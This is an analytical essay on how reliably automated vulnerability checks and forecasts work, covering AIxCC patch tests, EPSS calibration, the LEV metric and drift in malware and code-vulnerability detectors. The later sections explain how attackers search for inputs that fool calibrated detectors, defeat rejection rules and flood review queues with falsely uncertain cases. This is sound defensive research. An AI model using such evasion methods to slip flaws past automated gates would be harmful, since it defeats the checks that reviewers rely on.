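The results also suggest that skipping the test makes submissions less accurate. Three of the seven systems could submit patches for flaws they had not reproduced, and these three lost between 7% and 10% of their points to the accuracy penalty, while the other four lost less than 0.3%. Unproven patches may not fully explain the difference, because Theori's system also submitted early verdicts on other tools' bug reports and revised them later, which counted as inaccurate under the rules.

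Those verdicts came from a separate task in which teams had to decide whether other tools' bug reports were correct. Some teams asked a language model. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits accepted a report only if it matched a crash they had produced, and gave no verdict on the rest. Given the arithmetic, they were right to leave the question open when reproduction failed.

### What a successful test leaves open

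A crash in a test shows that the flaw exists, but attackers may be unable to reach it in a real installation. The AIxCC systems found crashes through harnesses, small programs that feed inputs directly to one part of the software. In a finished product, other code may reject those inputs first. Shaikh gives the same warning about FORGE, whose test applications have no login, firewall or limit on requests. Tests on these applications show that an attack is possible under favourable conditions.

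FORGE also shows that the results of such tests are only weakly related to the scores organisations use to set priorities. It reproduced nearly the same share of vulnerabilities at every level of EPSS, which forecasts whether a vulnerability will be exploited within 30 days.

| EPSS score | Share reproduced |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 68.6% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 68.0% |
| 1% to 10% | 67.7% |
| 10% or more | 62.5% |

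The last group contained only 32 vulnerabilities, so its lower figure amounts to two cases. The results varied just as little across levels of CVSS, the severity rating. Shaikh concludes that neither score predicts how far an attack on the code can go.

This does not count against EPSS, which forecasts what attackers will do. FORGE could not build or start a working test application in 179 of its 194 failures. Once it had one, it reproduced 96.5% of the vulnerabilities, so there was almost no variation for any score to predict. The flat rates mainly show that software is about as hard to build whether or not attackers are interested in it. Someone choosing what to patch has little reason to raise a flaw's 1% forecast after a successful test.

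The severity of a reported vulnerability is also uncertain. FORGE separates flaws that merely respond to an attack from those that expose data or give an attacker full control. Of the 424 vulnerabilities with a working test application, 19% only responded to the attack and 8% gave full control. A pass-or-fail test would have counted them all as successes. Anthropic's reviewers had to make the same distinction by hand, and it accounts for most of the gap between the 91% of reports that were real and the 62% that were as serious as the model had estimated.

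A proposed fix also needs testing, and rerunning the original attack shows only that the fix blocks that attack. AIxCC therefore required a patch to stop every crash that any team or the organisers had found for the same flaw, and to pass tests of the program's normal functions. It also banned patches that merely hide the problem. Its example is a patch that stops a program from wrongly releasing the same memory twice by never releasing any memory. The crash would disappear, but the program would use more and more memory.

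A patch can pass all the automatic checks and still be wrong, so when Zhang and colleagues tested two patching agents on the competition's 63 flaws, they had two people review each patch. The language models cost about $341 to run, and the manual review took two person-weeks.

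## How reliable are forecasts of which vulnerabilities will be exploited?

Running an attack can prove that a reported flaw is real, but no single test can show whether a forecast of exploitation was right. If EPSS gives a flaw a 1% chance of exploitation and attackers exploit it the next week, the forecast may still have been right. Forecasts have to be judged in groups, by checking whether attackers exploited about 1 in 100 of the flaws scored at 1%. Anyone can download the scores, but the record of attacks needed for this check is private.

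### From a CVE to a probability

EPSS bases its forecasts on features of each CVE, and nobody sets the weights of those features by hand. FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that hosts EPSS, lists the main kinds of features in its *Frequently Asked Questions*: whether attack code is available, how much people discuss the flaw, which vendor and product it affects, what type of weakness it is, and what an attacker needs to reach it.

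In the versions that FIRST documents, a learning algorithm called XGBoost combines the features using a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. One tree might raise the scores of flaws that attackers can reach over the internet and that have existing attack code, and slightly lower the rest. A calibration step then turns the model's output into a probability.

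The model's makers train it by reconstructing what was known about each CVE on each past day and comparing that with the attacks that followed. According to FIRST's description of the model, which ThreatCluster republished, they test it by training on 12 months of data that end two months ago, then forecasting the two months since, which the model has not seen. If the data were not split by date, attack code published in May could influence a "forecast" for April.

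The record of attacks comes from honeypots, network sensors and detection software on individual machines, and it includes failed attempts. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 vulnerabilities a month. EPSS uses a KEV listing as an input rather than counting it as an attack, because the listing shows only when CISA added the flaw, not when or how often attackers used it. FIRST thinks a listing could even make later attacks less likely, since defenders hurry to patch.

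Sensors report only the attacks that someone has programmed them to recognise. If no data supplier has written a detection rule for a flaw in hospital software, the flaw will look unexploited even if attackers use it every day. A model trained on this data may then learn to give similar flaws low scores. Those scores could be perfectly calibrated to what the sensors record and still understate the danger to hospitals.

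The versions of EPSS differ enough that a result for one is weak evidence about another. Version 1 had 16 variables and fitted in a spreadsheet, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* explains that version 1 predicted exploitation within a year of a flaw's publication. Version 2 introduced the 30-day forecast in February 2022 and used hundreds of variables. Version 3 followed in March 2023, version 4 in March 2025 and version 5 in June 2026.

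### Probability and percentile

EPSS publishes a percentile with each probability, and the percentile can be far higher than the probability. Romanosky and Jacobs, in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, report that a vulnerability with a 10% probability was at about the 88th percentile in March 2022. The two numbers converge near the top of the scale. Radical Notion's *Get EPSS*, the documentation for a data service, lists CVE-2025-55182 with a probability of 99.6% and a percentile of 99.9 on 22 July 2026.

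Only the EPSS probability can be used in calculations. If an organisation has 100 flaws scored at 1% each, it should expect attackers to use one of them, on average, in the next 30 days. If the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers use at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. EPSS counts attempts that any of its sensors records anywhere, so neither figure is the organisation's own chance of being attacked.

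A percentile also depends on which flaws are ranked. A flaw at the 88th percentile of all CVEs could be the least likely to be attacked of the 50 on one company's servers. Romanosky and Jacobs therefore recommend publishing the probability first and the percentile beside it, as in "15.3% (92nd)", and stating clearly when the percentile is based on only a subset of CVEs.

### What the makers' results show

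FIRST compared two patching rules on 139,473 CVEs that had a CVSS score on 1 October 2023, when version 3 was in use. Over the next 30 days, its sensors detected attacks on 3,852 of them.

| Rule | Flaws selected | Of these, exploited | Share of exploited flaws captured | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63% | 65% |

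The EPSS rule required less than a twentieth as much work as the CVSS rule and captured about three-quarters as many exploited vulnerabilities. FIRST stresses that it chose the 10% threshold arbitrarily and doesn't recommend it.

These results also allow a rough check of calibration. FIRST adds that a threshold of 50% would capture around 45% of the exploited flaws, with a precision of around 85%. By subtraction, some 1,700 flaws scored between 10% and 50%, and attackers used about 41% of them. Of the 135,738 flaws that scored below 10%, attackers used 1,417, or 1%. Each share falls within its range of scores, as it would for a calibrated model, but the ranges are wide enough to hide large errors. Low scores are far more common than high ones, so most scores in the middle range may well have been under 30%. If so, the forecasts for that range were too low.

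Empirical Security reports that version 5 scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4, on a measure of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Both versions were tested on the same data on 4 May 2026. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025, so version 5 ranks flaws substantially better than version 4 and far better than chance. The measure depends only on the order in which a model ranks flaws, so it does not assess calibration.

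Empirical Security says it also improved the calibration of version 5, but its announcement gives no figures. For version 4, the company's *Probability and Prediction* describes the right test, a plot of forecasts against outcomes, but the accompanying text gives no calibration error. FIRST says it checks forecasts against later observations but doesn't state how closely they agree. Readers therefore have to rely mostly on the makers' word that a score of 20% means an "empirically validated" 20% chance.

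An average calibration error could be misleading because nearly all CVEs have very low scores. Suppose 300,000 CVEs score 0.1% each, but attackers exploit 0.3% of them. The calibration error is only 0.2 percentage points, but attackers exploit 900 CVEs, three times the 300 predicted. A useful report would show results for low scores separately and give the ratio of exploited CVEs to the number predicted.

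FIRST does not release the attack data, the model or the code. It explains that several commercial partners agreed to share their data only if it stayed secret, and that its main aim is to offer accurate scores for free. This is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from calculating the calibration error for any version of the model. They also cannot find out whether scores are too low for products that few sensors monitor, or how much the forecasts would change if one large data supplier left.

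### A test against later KEV listings

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, used later KEV listings as the outcome instead of the private data. They took the CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025, and a second group from January to March 2026. For each CVE, they reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores from 30 days after publication, and they removed the CVEs already in KEV by then. They used each scoring system to select 5% of the remaining CVEs, and counted a selection as correct if the CVE entered KEV within the following 180 days.

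| | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible CVEs | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Selected by each system | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later KEV listings | 40 | 11 |
| Captured by EPSS version 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Captured by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Possible range for CVSS, depending on ties | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Captured by neither | 21 | 6 |

In 2025, EPSS captured 16 of the 40 flaws, eight times as many as random selection would have. In early 2026, CVSS captured one more than EPSS, but that result depends on the rule for breaking ties. CVSS has only 101 possible scores, and 1,434 flaws tied at the cutoff score of 9.8, though the list had room for only 589 of them.

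Martinuz and Ceravolo filled the 589 places for tied flaws with those published first, and the list filled up at flaws published on 11 February. Three of the tied flaws that later entered KEV had appeared before that date, while a fourth appeared on 11 March and missed the list. Filling the places at random would have given CVSS an average of 2.6 captures instead of 4, slightly fewer than EPSS's 3. In 2025, no choice among the tied flaws could have lifted CVSS above 9 captures, so EPSS's lead that year did not depend on ties.

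The CVSS results also depend on who assigned the scores. In both periods, about 60% of the flaws had a score from a software vendor or another outside provider instead of the US National Vulnerability Database. When Martinuz and Ceravolo ignored the outside scores, CVSS captured 1 of the 40 flaws in 2025 and none of the 11 in early 2026.

The results were similar at other budgets. In 2025, EPSS captured more flaws than CVSS at 1% (8 to 5) and at 10% (20 to 9), although at 1% a different choice among tied flaws could have put CVSS ahead. In early 2026, EPSS captured no more flaws with a 10% budget than with 5%, and 8 of the 11 flaws that CISA later listed were outside its top 10%.

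In 2025, EPSS alone captured 14 flaws and CVSS alone captured 3. If the systems were equally good and the flaws independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Related flaws may enter KEV together rather than independently, so Martinuz and Ceravolo do not make this calculation. The early 2026 group is too small to rank the two systems. EPSS captured 3 of the 11 flaws, so its true capture rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 61%.

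The date of a decision matters because scores can change after a vulnerability is published, and a team that checks only once can miss later warnings. A week after publication, for example, CVE-2025-68613 had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS score of 3.5%, and it was on both systems' lists. By day 30, the National Vulnerability Database had rated it 8.8, which dropped it from the CVSS list, while its EPSS score had risen to 64%. CISA added it to KEV in March 2026.

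A KEV listing is a poor substitute for the event that EPSS forecasts. EPSS predicts attempts within 30 days, but the test allowed 180 days for a listing, and the listing date does not show when attacks began. KEV is also far smaller than the record of attacks behind EPSS. The 2025 group had 40 late listings, while that record shows about 12,000 exploited flaws in a typical month. If EPSS ranked a flaw highly and attackers then tried it every week, the test would still count that as a false alarm unless CISA listed the flaw. Even a perfect list of 1,919 flaws could have contained only 40 correct ones, a precision of 2%, and EPSS reached 0.8%.

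The main test excludes flaws already in KEV by day 30, so it leaves out those that CISA listed fastest. In the 2025 group, CISA had listed 92 flaws by then, more than twice as many as it listed later. With the decision moved to day 7, EPSS captured 23 of 60 later listings and CVSS captured 14. In early 2026, EPSS captured 6 of 16 and CVSS captured 5. All the EPSS scores came from version 4, and the test used only their order, so the results provide no evidence about calibration or about version 5.

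### Flaws that attackers have already used

EPSS is trained on past attacks, but it does not take past attacks on a flaw as an input when scoring that flaw. Mell and Spring point out that its scores are therefore too low for flaws that attackers have already used. A recorded attack shows that the flaw is useful to attackers, that they have a working method and can reach vulnerable machines, and that sensors can recognise the attack. Attackers also have little reason to stop using a method that works.

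A model's scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be far off for some flaws. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 1,000 flaws and gives each a 7% chance of being exploited. Attackers used 100 of these flaws last month and will use 60 of them again, along with 10 of the other 900. The scores are perfectly calibrated because attackers will use 70 of the 1,000 flaws, but the true chance is 60% for the flaws attacked last month and about 1% for the rest.

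FIRST tried adding recent attacks as an input, but the model then gave very low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack. It treated those flaws as if they had not been attacked, which defeated the purpose of warning people before attacks are visible. Another reason FIRST gives for excluding recent attacks is that a score that jumped after each one would reveal what its data partners sell, and they might stop sharing it.

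Mell and Spring were writing about version 3, and FIRST's explanation dates from the same period. The limitation probably remains in version 5. The announcement lists better modelling, calibration and data on attack code, but doesn't mention past attacks as an input. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation*, written after the release, concedes the point to customers who ask why anyone should predict exploitation that sensors already observe. Neither text explicitly states how version 5 treats past attacks. FIRST advises users to let evidence of current exploitation override the score, so they can follow its advice without knowing.

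### Estimating past exploitation from old forecasts

That advice works only if someone has noticed the attacks and told the defender. Mell and Spring proposed a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) to estimate the probability that a flaw has been exploited at some point, even if it is not in KEV. LEV divides the time since the flaw's first EPSS score into windows of 30 days and combines the scores:

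LEV ≥ 1 − Π (1 − p_i × w_i/30), multiplied over all windows i.

Here p_i is the EPSS score on the first day of window i, and w_i is the window's length in days, which is 30 for every window except possibly the last. Each factor is the chance that the flaw went unused during one window. Their product is the chance that it was never used, so 1 minus the product is the chance that attackers used it at least once.

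Twelve windows, each with a 5% chance of exploitation, would give a combined probability of 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plug-in, scored no higher than 16% in any of its 20 windows, yet its LEV was 70%. Mell and Spring suggest using such results to find flaws that may be missing from KEV. Several hundred vulnerabilities had an LEV of almost 100%, and many of those were in none of the catalogues they tested.

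Multiplying the scores in this way treats each window as independent, but attacks tend to recur on the same flaws, so the result is too high. In the extreme case, attackers exploit the same 5% of a group of flaws every month and none of the others. EPSS might correctly give every flaw in the group 5% each month, but after a year attackers would have exploited only 5% of the flaws, not the 46% that multiplying the scores gives.

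Mell and Spring nevertheless present LEV as a lower bound, hence the "≥" in the formula. They argue that EPSS is too low for flaws with a history of attacks, so the true figure can only be higher. This argument is doubtful because each factor in the product should be the chance that a flaw goes unused *given that nobody has used it before*, and EPSS is not too low for flaws that nobody has used. In the example with 1,000 flaws, LEV gives 7% when the true figure is about 1%. Mell and Spring do list a wrong assumption of independence as a possible source of error, and warn that it could amplify small mistakes.

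Miscalibrated scores have a similar effect. If the true chance in each of the twelve windows were 2.5% instead of 5%, the correct result would be 26% instead of 46%. Mell and Spring acknowledge that LEV's margin of error is unknown. Measuring it would require records of when attackers first used each flaw, and they asked companies with such records to come forward.

Comparing totals gives a rough check on LEV. Applied to all 273,979 CVEs in January 2025, LEV implied that 39,925 had been exploited, while Empirical Security's monitoring covers just over 18,000 exploited CVEs. The two numbers need not match, because the company calls its figure an understatement and Mell and Spring warn that the scores for older flaws are less accurate. Still, LEV's total is higher, as one would expect if it ignores repeated attacks on the same flaws. For the 66,125 newest CVEs, which had version 3 scores throughout,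 LEV implied that 1,006, or 1.5%, had been exploited.

LEV cannot replace CISA's KEV catalogue either. Even a list of every flaw with an LEV above 10% contained at most 60% of the flaws in KEV. Most flaws have a very low LEV, but there are so many of them that attackers will have exploited a fair number, and LEV does not identify which ones.

### Scores that people adjust

Mell and Spring also suggest combining the three sources by giving each flaw the higher of its EPSS score and its LEV, or 100% if it is in KEV. The result is useful for ranking flaws, but it is no longer the probability of any one event. A flaw with an EPSS score of 2% and an LEV of 70% would receive 70%, the estimated probability that it has already been exploited, although the chance of an attack in the next month may be close to 2%.

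Empirical Security makes the same objection to vendors who adjust EPSS scores without checking the results against outcomes. It adds that customers can no longer use such scores to calculate an expected loss or to predict how much work a given threshold will create. FIRST likewise rejects raising the scores of exploited vulnerabilities to 100%, because some of them will not be attacked in the next 30 days and the new score would have no basis in data.

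Despite this objection, an organisation can still use local knowledge without altering the score. Suppose EPSS gives a flaw a 2% chance of being exploited, and the security team estimates that any attacks on it would have a 10% chance of reaching a particular internal server. The chance of an attack on that server is then 2% × 10%, or 0.2%. This is the probability of a different event from the one EPSS scores, and if it turns out to be wrong, the team can investigate which of the two numbers was wrong.

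Empirical Security's *EPSS Model* promotes paid support for EPSS and the firm's commercial alternative, models that use an organisation's own data. Few organisations record enough attacks to calibrate such a model, a statistical problem the company does not discuss. If an organisation has 200 vulnerabilities and sees attacks on two of them in a month, it cannot tell whether its forecasts should have averaged 1% or 2%, because two attacks would be unsurprising in either case.

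### What a new version does to a fixed threshold

EPSS scores change whenever its makers release a new model. According to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, EPSS rated that flaw at 0.04% until 15 June 2026, when version 5 took over and the score rose to 0.71%, about 18 times as high. Cvelogic also lists increases that day for three other flaws, from 0.09% to 0.69% (*CVE-2026-5613*), from 0.07% to 0.21% (*CVE-2026-5913*) and from 0.15% to 0.30% (*CVE-2026-5877*). These figures come from a third-party tracker, but FIRST publishes the official scores in daily files marked with the model version, so a team can compare the scores of its own flaws on 14 and 15 June.

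New information about a flaw can also change its score, but four scores jumping on the release date suggests that the new model was the cause. A team that patched everything above 0.5% would have added the first two flaws to its list overnight, with no sign that attackers had changed their behaviour. Four examples are too few to show whether scores rose in general. The effect can also differ between low and high scores. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a comparison of versions 3 and 4, found that their thresholds crossed at around 2.5%, which suggests that the new version gave some teams more work and others less.

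A flaw's score can jump between versions even if the old score was well calibrated. Suppose the old version gave 10,000 flaws a 0.1% chance each, and attackers used 10 of them, as predicted. A better model might identify 1,000 of these flaws as riskier and raise their scores sevenfold to 0.7%, while lowering the other 9,000 to about 0.03%. It would still predict that attackers would use about 10 flaws in total. Both versions would be calibrated, but the newer one would be more useful because it shows which 1,000 flaws account for most of the expected attacks.

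A team that based its threshold on the costs of patching and of a successful attack should keep it when a new model version is released, because a 1% chance of exploitation justifies the same expense whichever version produced the estimate. This assumes that both versions are calibrated, which outsiders cannot check. If the team instead chose the threshold because it produced about 200 patches a month, it needs to recount the flaws above it after each release. A percentile cut-off would keep the share of all CVEs above it steady, but the number of the team's own flaws above it could still change, and the threshold would no longer be tied to cost. Empirical Security also sells continued access to versions 3 and 4, which gives customers time to adapt but leaves them relying on a model that its makers consider out of date.

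## What happens to confidence when software changes or attackers adapt?

A new version of EPSS changes the scores even when the vulnerabilities stay the same. Calibration can also worsen without any change to the model, because a team measures it on one population of cases. If the software or the attackers then change, a model that was well calibrated last year can be badly calibrated today.

### Three changes, and what recalibration repairs

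*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes changes in the inputs x, in the base rate of the outcome y, and in the relation between them, P(y|x). Security researchers often call all three "concept drift" because it is hard to tell how much each contributed to a model's errors. The distinction matters for calibration because a new calibration set drawn from current cases can fully correct only for a change in the base rate.

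If only the base rate of vulnerabilities changes, and vulnerable and non-vulnerable code each look the same as before, the model's ranking is as good as it was. A fresh calibration set can correct the probabilities, as can Elkan's formula, which needs only an estimate of the new base rate.

New kinds of code or flaw do more damage because they also weaken the model's ranking of functions. Suppose a company buys another firm's software, and 55% of the functions the model scores at 80% there are vulnerable, as are 45% of those it scores at 20%. With labelled functions from the new code, the team can correct the scores to 55% and 45%. The corrected scores are accurate, but they are so close that they hardly help the team decide which functions to check. Improving the ranking requires training on the new code or giving the model more information about it.

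A flaw's chance of exploitation can change even if the model's inputs stay the same. For example, a model trained on past data might give flaws without public attack code a 1% chance of exploitation. If attackers then acquire tools that write such code for them, the actual chance might rise to 3%. Recalibrating the model on outcomes collected after the change would correct the average, but it would not identify which of these flaws attackers now prefer unless one of the model's inputs distinguishes them. The correction would also last only until attackers changed their methods again.

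### Detectors on unfamiliar code

Rathnasuriya and Yang could not measure these effects because their training, calibration and test functions came from the same two projects. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) tested unfamiliar code. They collected 8,065 pairs, each containing a vulnerable C or C++ function and its repaired version. Some test pairs involved new repair patterns, projects absent from the training data, or flaws published in 2024.

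The 1,690 test functions were sorted into ten equal groups by their distance to the most similar training function, measured using the internal representation of the small code model CodeBERT. Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy fell from 68% in the closest group to 54% in the farthest (guessing would score 50%), but its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%. The model was overconfident by 13 points on the most familiar code and by 24 on the least familiar, so a single correction for all functions would be wrong for both.

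Unfamiliar projects were the hardest. On these, a fine-tuned CodeBERT was right 52% of the time and flagged 51% of the repaired functions as vulnerable. These figures imply that it missed about 46% of the vulnerable functions. The flaws from 2024 were farther from the training data on average, yet accuracy on them was higher, at 57%, so distance from the training data is only a rough guide to reliability.

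CodeBERT correctly labelled both a vulnerable function and its repaired version in only 19% of the pairs from unfamiliar projects, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The figures imply that it gave both versions the same label in about two-thirds of the pairs, which always makes one label right and one wrong. It therefore usually failed to distinguish the repaired version from the vulnerable one, which is a simpler explanation for the low score than Ievtushenko and colleagues' inference that the model systematically misjudges repairs.

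Distance can still help select predictions. CodeBERT was right 72% of the time in the closest three groups and 53% of the time in the farthest four. But the same kind of distance ranked Qwen2.5-Coder's errors only slightly better than chance (0.556, where 0.5 is chance). The test also left out ordinary code that had never needed a security fix, and it shortened long functions to the lines around the known repair, which nobody could do for an undiscovered flaw.

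### Android malware detectors under shift and attack

Malware research has a longer record on this question, because researchers can collect dated samples and alter them on purpose. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, built 24 detectors of malicious Android apps by combining four neural-network architectures with six treatments of uncertainty. The treatments were no correction, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, two kinds of ensemble, and variational Bayesian inference, which learns a range of values for each weight and draws a new network from those ranges for every run.

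They trained the detectors on Drebin, an older collection of apps, and tested them on other Drebin apps and on apps from another source, VirusShare. They also altered 1,100 malicious apps to look harmless without changing what they do. The table gives the range across the six treatments. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on malicious apps and its accuracy on harmless ones.

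| Architecture | Balanced accuracy, same source | Balanced accuracy, other source | Malware caught, unaltered | Malware caught, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 98% | 77–87% | 96–97% | 0% |
| MultimodalNN | 96–99% | 77–82% | 97–98% | 0% |
| DeepDroid | 93–97% | 70–74% | 87–95% | 84–94% |
| Droidetec | 97–98% | 70–74% | 98–99% | 66–81% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from at most 0.015 on Drebin apps to between 0.21 and 0.48 on VirusShare apps. Part of this increase reflects a changed base rate, since 12% of the Drebin apps were malicious but 97% of the VirusShare apps were. Temperature scaling, which Li and colleagues had fitted to Drebin, left the error on VirusShare almost unchanged. For the DeepDrebin detector, the ECE was 0.359 without scaling, 0.363 with it, and 0.210 with variational inference.

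When Li and colleagues discarded the predictions with high entropy, the detectors with better corrections became more accurate on the rest. Uncorrected detectors improved little because almost all their predictions had low entropy. The results were weaker for gradual change. Detectors trained on apps from 2014 performed worse on apps from the next two years, and most of them still gave most apps low entropy. Li and colleagues say in their summary that uncertainty helps under shift, but they conclude in their detailed findings that the detectors could not cope effectively with change over time.

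Under the strongest attack, uncertainty estimates were useless for DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN. Both labelled every altered malicious app harmless, with an ECE of at least 0.99 under all six treatments. Because they were almost completely certain of these wrong answers, a rule that rejects uncertain predictions would have rejected none of them. DeepDroid held up better because it uses the sequence of program instructions, which this attack did not target. Even its uncorrected version caught 85% of the altered malware, so the protection came from its inputs rather than the correction.

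### Why deception defeats a confidence score

A calibrated detector's confidence matches its accuracy on the code it normally receives, but an attacker can search for code that it gets wrong. Suppose a vulnerable function can be rewritten in many ways without removing the flaw, and a detector labels one in 10,000 of these versions "clean" with 99% confidence. An honest programmer would almost never write one of the mislabeled versions. An attacker needs only one, and should find about five by testing 50,000 versions.

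An attacker can defeat the confidence score with the same method used to evade the detector, which is to search for changes that raise the probability of "clean". The label changes once that probability passes 50%, and pushing it towards 100% also widens the margin and lowers the entropy. The attacker can target an ensemble's average probability in the same way, and the members' disagreement disappears as that average approaches 100%. The attacker doesn't need access to the real detector either. Li and colleagues designed their altered apps against a stand-in they had trained themselves.

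*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) explains that an attacker who knows a rejection rule can search for inputs that it won't reject. To withstand this, a model would need consistently low confidence around ordinary inputs, so that it makes no confident but wrong predictions on nearby inputs. One training method encourages this by teaching the model to spread its probability more evenly as an input moves in the direction of an attack.

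Some attacks change a model's uncertainty without changing the label it predicts. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that make wrong predictions look certain, so that they escape review, and others that make correct predictions look doubtful. The second kind could fill the review queue with harmless cases. If a team can review 40 changes a day and an attacker makes 400 harmless ones look uncertain, a dangerous change may wait more than a week for review.

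*Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) argues that altered malware often resembles few of a detector's training examples, and that the detector may still call it harmless with more than 99% confidence. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) found that accurate Android malware classifiers can still have unreliable confidence when the data shifts. It also found that sophisticated uncertainty methods may do no better than plain softmax scores, which is less encouraging than Li and colleagues' results for variational inference.

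The evidence is thinner for code models, because Ievtushenko and colleagues tested natural changes and not attempts to deceive. Code models probably have the same weakness, though, since Nguyen Tung and colleagues found that detectors often rely on lines unrelated to the flaw. A contributor could therefore try to slip a flaw past an automatic gate by renaming variables or adding lines that never run.

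### Rejecting cases that do not fit

Conformal prediction guarantees its error rate only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, used the same statistics to detect when malware has changed too much for a classifier's predictions to be trusted. Barbero and colleagues refined the method, called conformal evaluation, in a system named Transcendent. It works as follows:

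1. Choose a measure α of how poorly a case fits a class. If a classifier draws a boundary between harmless and malicious apps, an app close to the boundary fits poorly.
2. Compute α for a calibration set of labelled apps.
3. When a new app arrives, let the classifier predict its label, and compute the app's credibility, which is the share of calibration apps with that label that fit as poorly or worse: |{i : α_i ≥ α_new}| / n.
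4. Accept the prediction if the credibility reaches the threshold for that label. Otherwise quarantine the app for an expert or a further test.

For example, if the classifier labels an app harmless, and 20 of 1,000 harmless calibration apps fit that label no better, the credibility is 2%, and a system with a 5% threshold rejects the prediction. About 5% of familiar harmless apps would also fall below that threshold, so low credibility does not prove that anything has changed. Barbero and colleagues searched for the two thresholds that gave the highest F1 on accepted predictions while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration apps.

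The original version retrained the classifier once for every training app, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on Barbero and colleagues' data. One of their replacements, which sets aside a single calibration set, took 11.5 hours. Another divides the data into ten parts, trains ten classifiers, and accepts a prediction by majority vote. Barbero and colleagues trained on Android apps from 2014 and tested on each month from 2015 to 2018, using 259,235 apps in all. The table gives the F1 averaged over those 48 months.

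| Basis for rejection | No rejection | Accepted predictions | Rejected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility, one calibration set | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Credibility, vote of ten | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Classifier's probabilities, one calibration set | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Classifier's probabilities, vote of ten | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Credibility separated good predictions from bad ones, but the classifier's own probabilities barely did. An ordinary conformal predictor with a reject option also failed on these apps because they were no longer exchangeable with the training data. It did much better on a collection of PDF files that changed little.

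The F1 of zero shows that the classifier recognised none of the rejected malware. It does not show that the classifier would have misclassified every rejected app, as Barbero and colleagues conclude, because F1 does not count harmless apps correctly labelled harmless. The quarantine could contain many of these, and holding each one delays a legitimate developer.

The share of rejected apps started near 15% and rose over the years. Rejections averaged 26 apps a day, which Barbero and colleagues compare with an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. But their dataset contains only about 142 apps a day. At a rejection rate of 15%, an app store that received 10,000 a day would have to examine 1,500. The thresholds can instead be set to minimise rejections while keeping the F1 on the calibration set at 0.8 or more. In a test of this setting, rejections stayed below 10%, but the F1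 of accepted predictions fell as the malware changed.

Conformal evaluation would probably help vulnerability detectors less than it helps malware detectors, because it removes unfamiliar cases and the vulnerability detectors tested on Devign were wrong on more than a third of familiar functions. It also offers no clear defence against an attacker who knows the rejection rule. If credibility is based on distance from the decision boundary, malware altered to fall far on the "harmless" side will have high credibility.

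In intrusion detection, where new attacks produce unfamiliar network traffic, some systems use a second model to predict whether the classifier's output is correct. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) trains such a model on the classifier's inputs, combined with either its output probabilities or measures of how much each input influenced the prediction. This avoids retraining the classifier. But the second model learns from errors on past traffic, so both models may be wrong about an attack unlike anything in that traffic.

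### The surge of new CVEs in 2026

The population of vulnerabilities that exploitation forecasts cover also changes. In June, FIRST raised its 2026 forecast to about 66,000 new CVEs. By the end of April, there had been 6,420 more CVEs than projected, an excess of 46.3% (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*).

That percentage exaggerates how wrong the earlier forecast was. The *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) bases the comparison on a monthly projection that adds up to 43,757 for the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reported that FIRST's median forecast in February was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. The new figure is 11% above that median and well within the interval.

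Sources disagree somewhat about why CVEs are rising. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes the rise mostly to AI tools that search for flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also cites structural changes in reporting. According to the half-year update, volumes could drop if GitHub's campaign to add missing records ends, so some of the increase reflects record-keeping rather than new discoveries.

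The effect on the base rate of exploitation depends on what attackers do with the additional flaws. Suppose they would normally exploit 2,200 of 44,000 new flaws, or 5%. If another 22,000 appear and attackers ignore them all, the share falls to 3.3%. A model that could not distinguish the additional flaws from the usual ones would predict 3,300 exploited flaws, 50% more than the true number. If attackers instead use AI tools to turn more flaws into working attacks, the share could rise above 5% and the forecasts would be too low. Forecasters cannot tell which is happening from the number of CVEs alone.

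The surge also affects the labels that detectors learn from. When an AI tool finds an old flaw in a function that researchers had labelled clean, the label changes to vulnerable. The measured base rate rises although the code is the same, and earlier tests may have counted a correct warning about that function as a false alarm.

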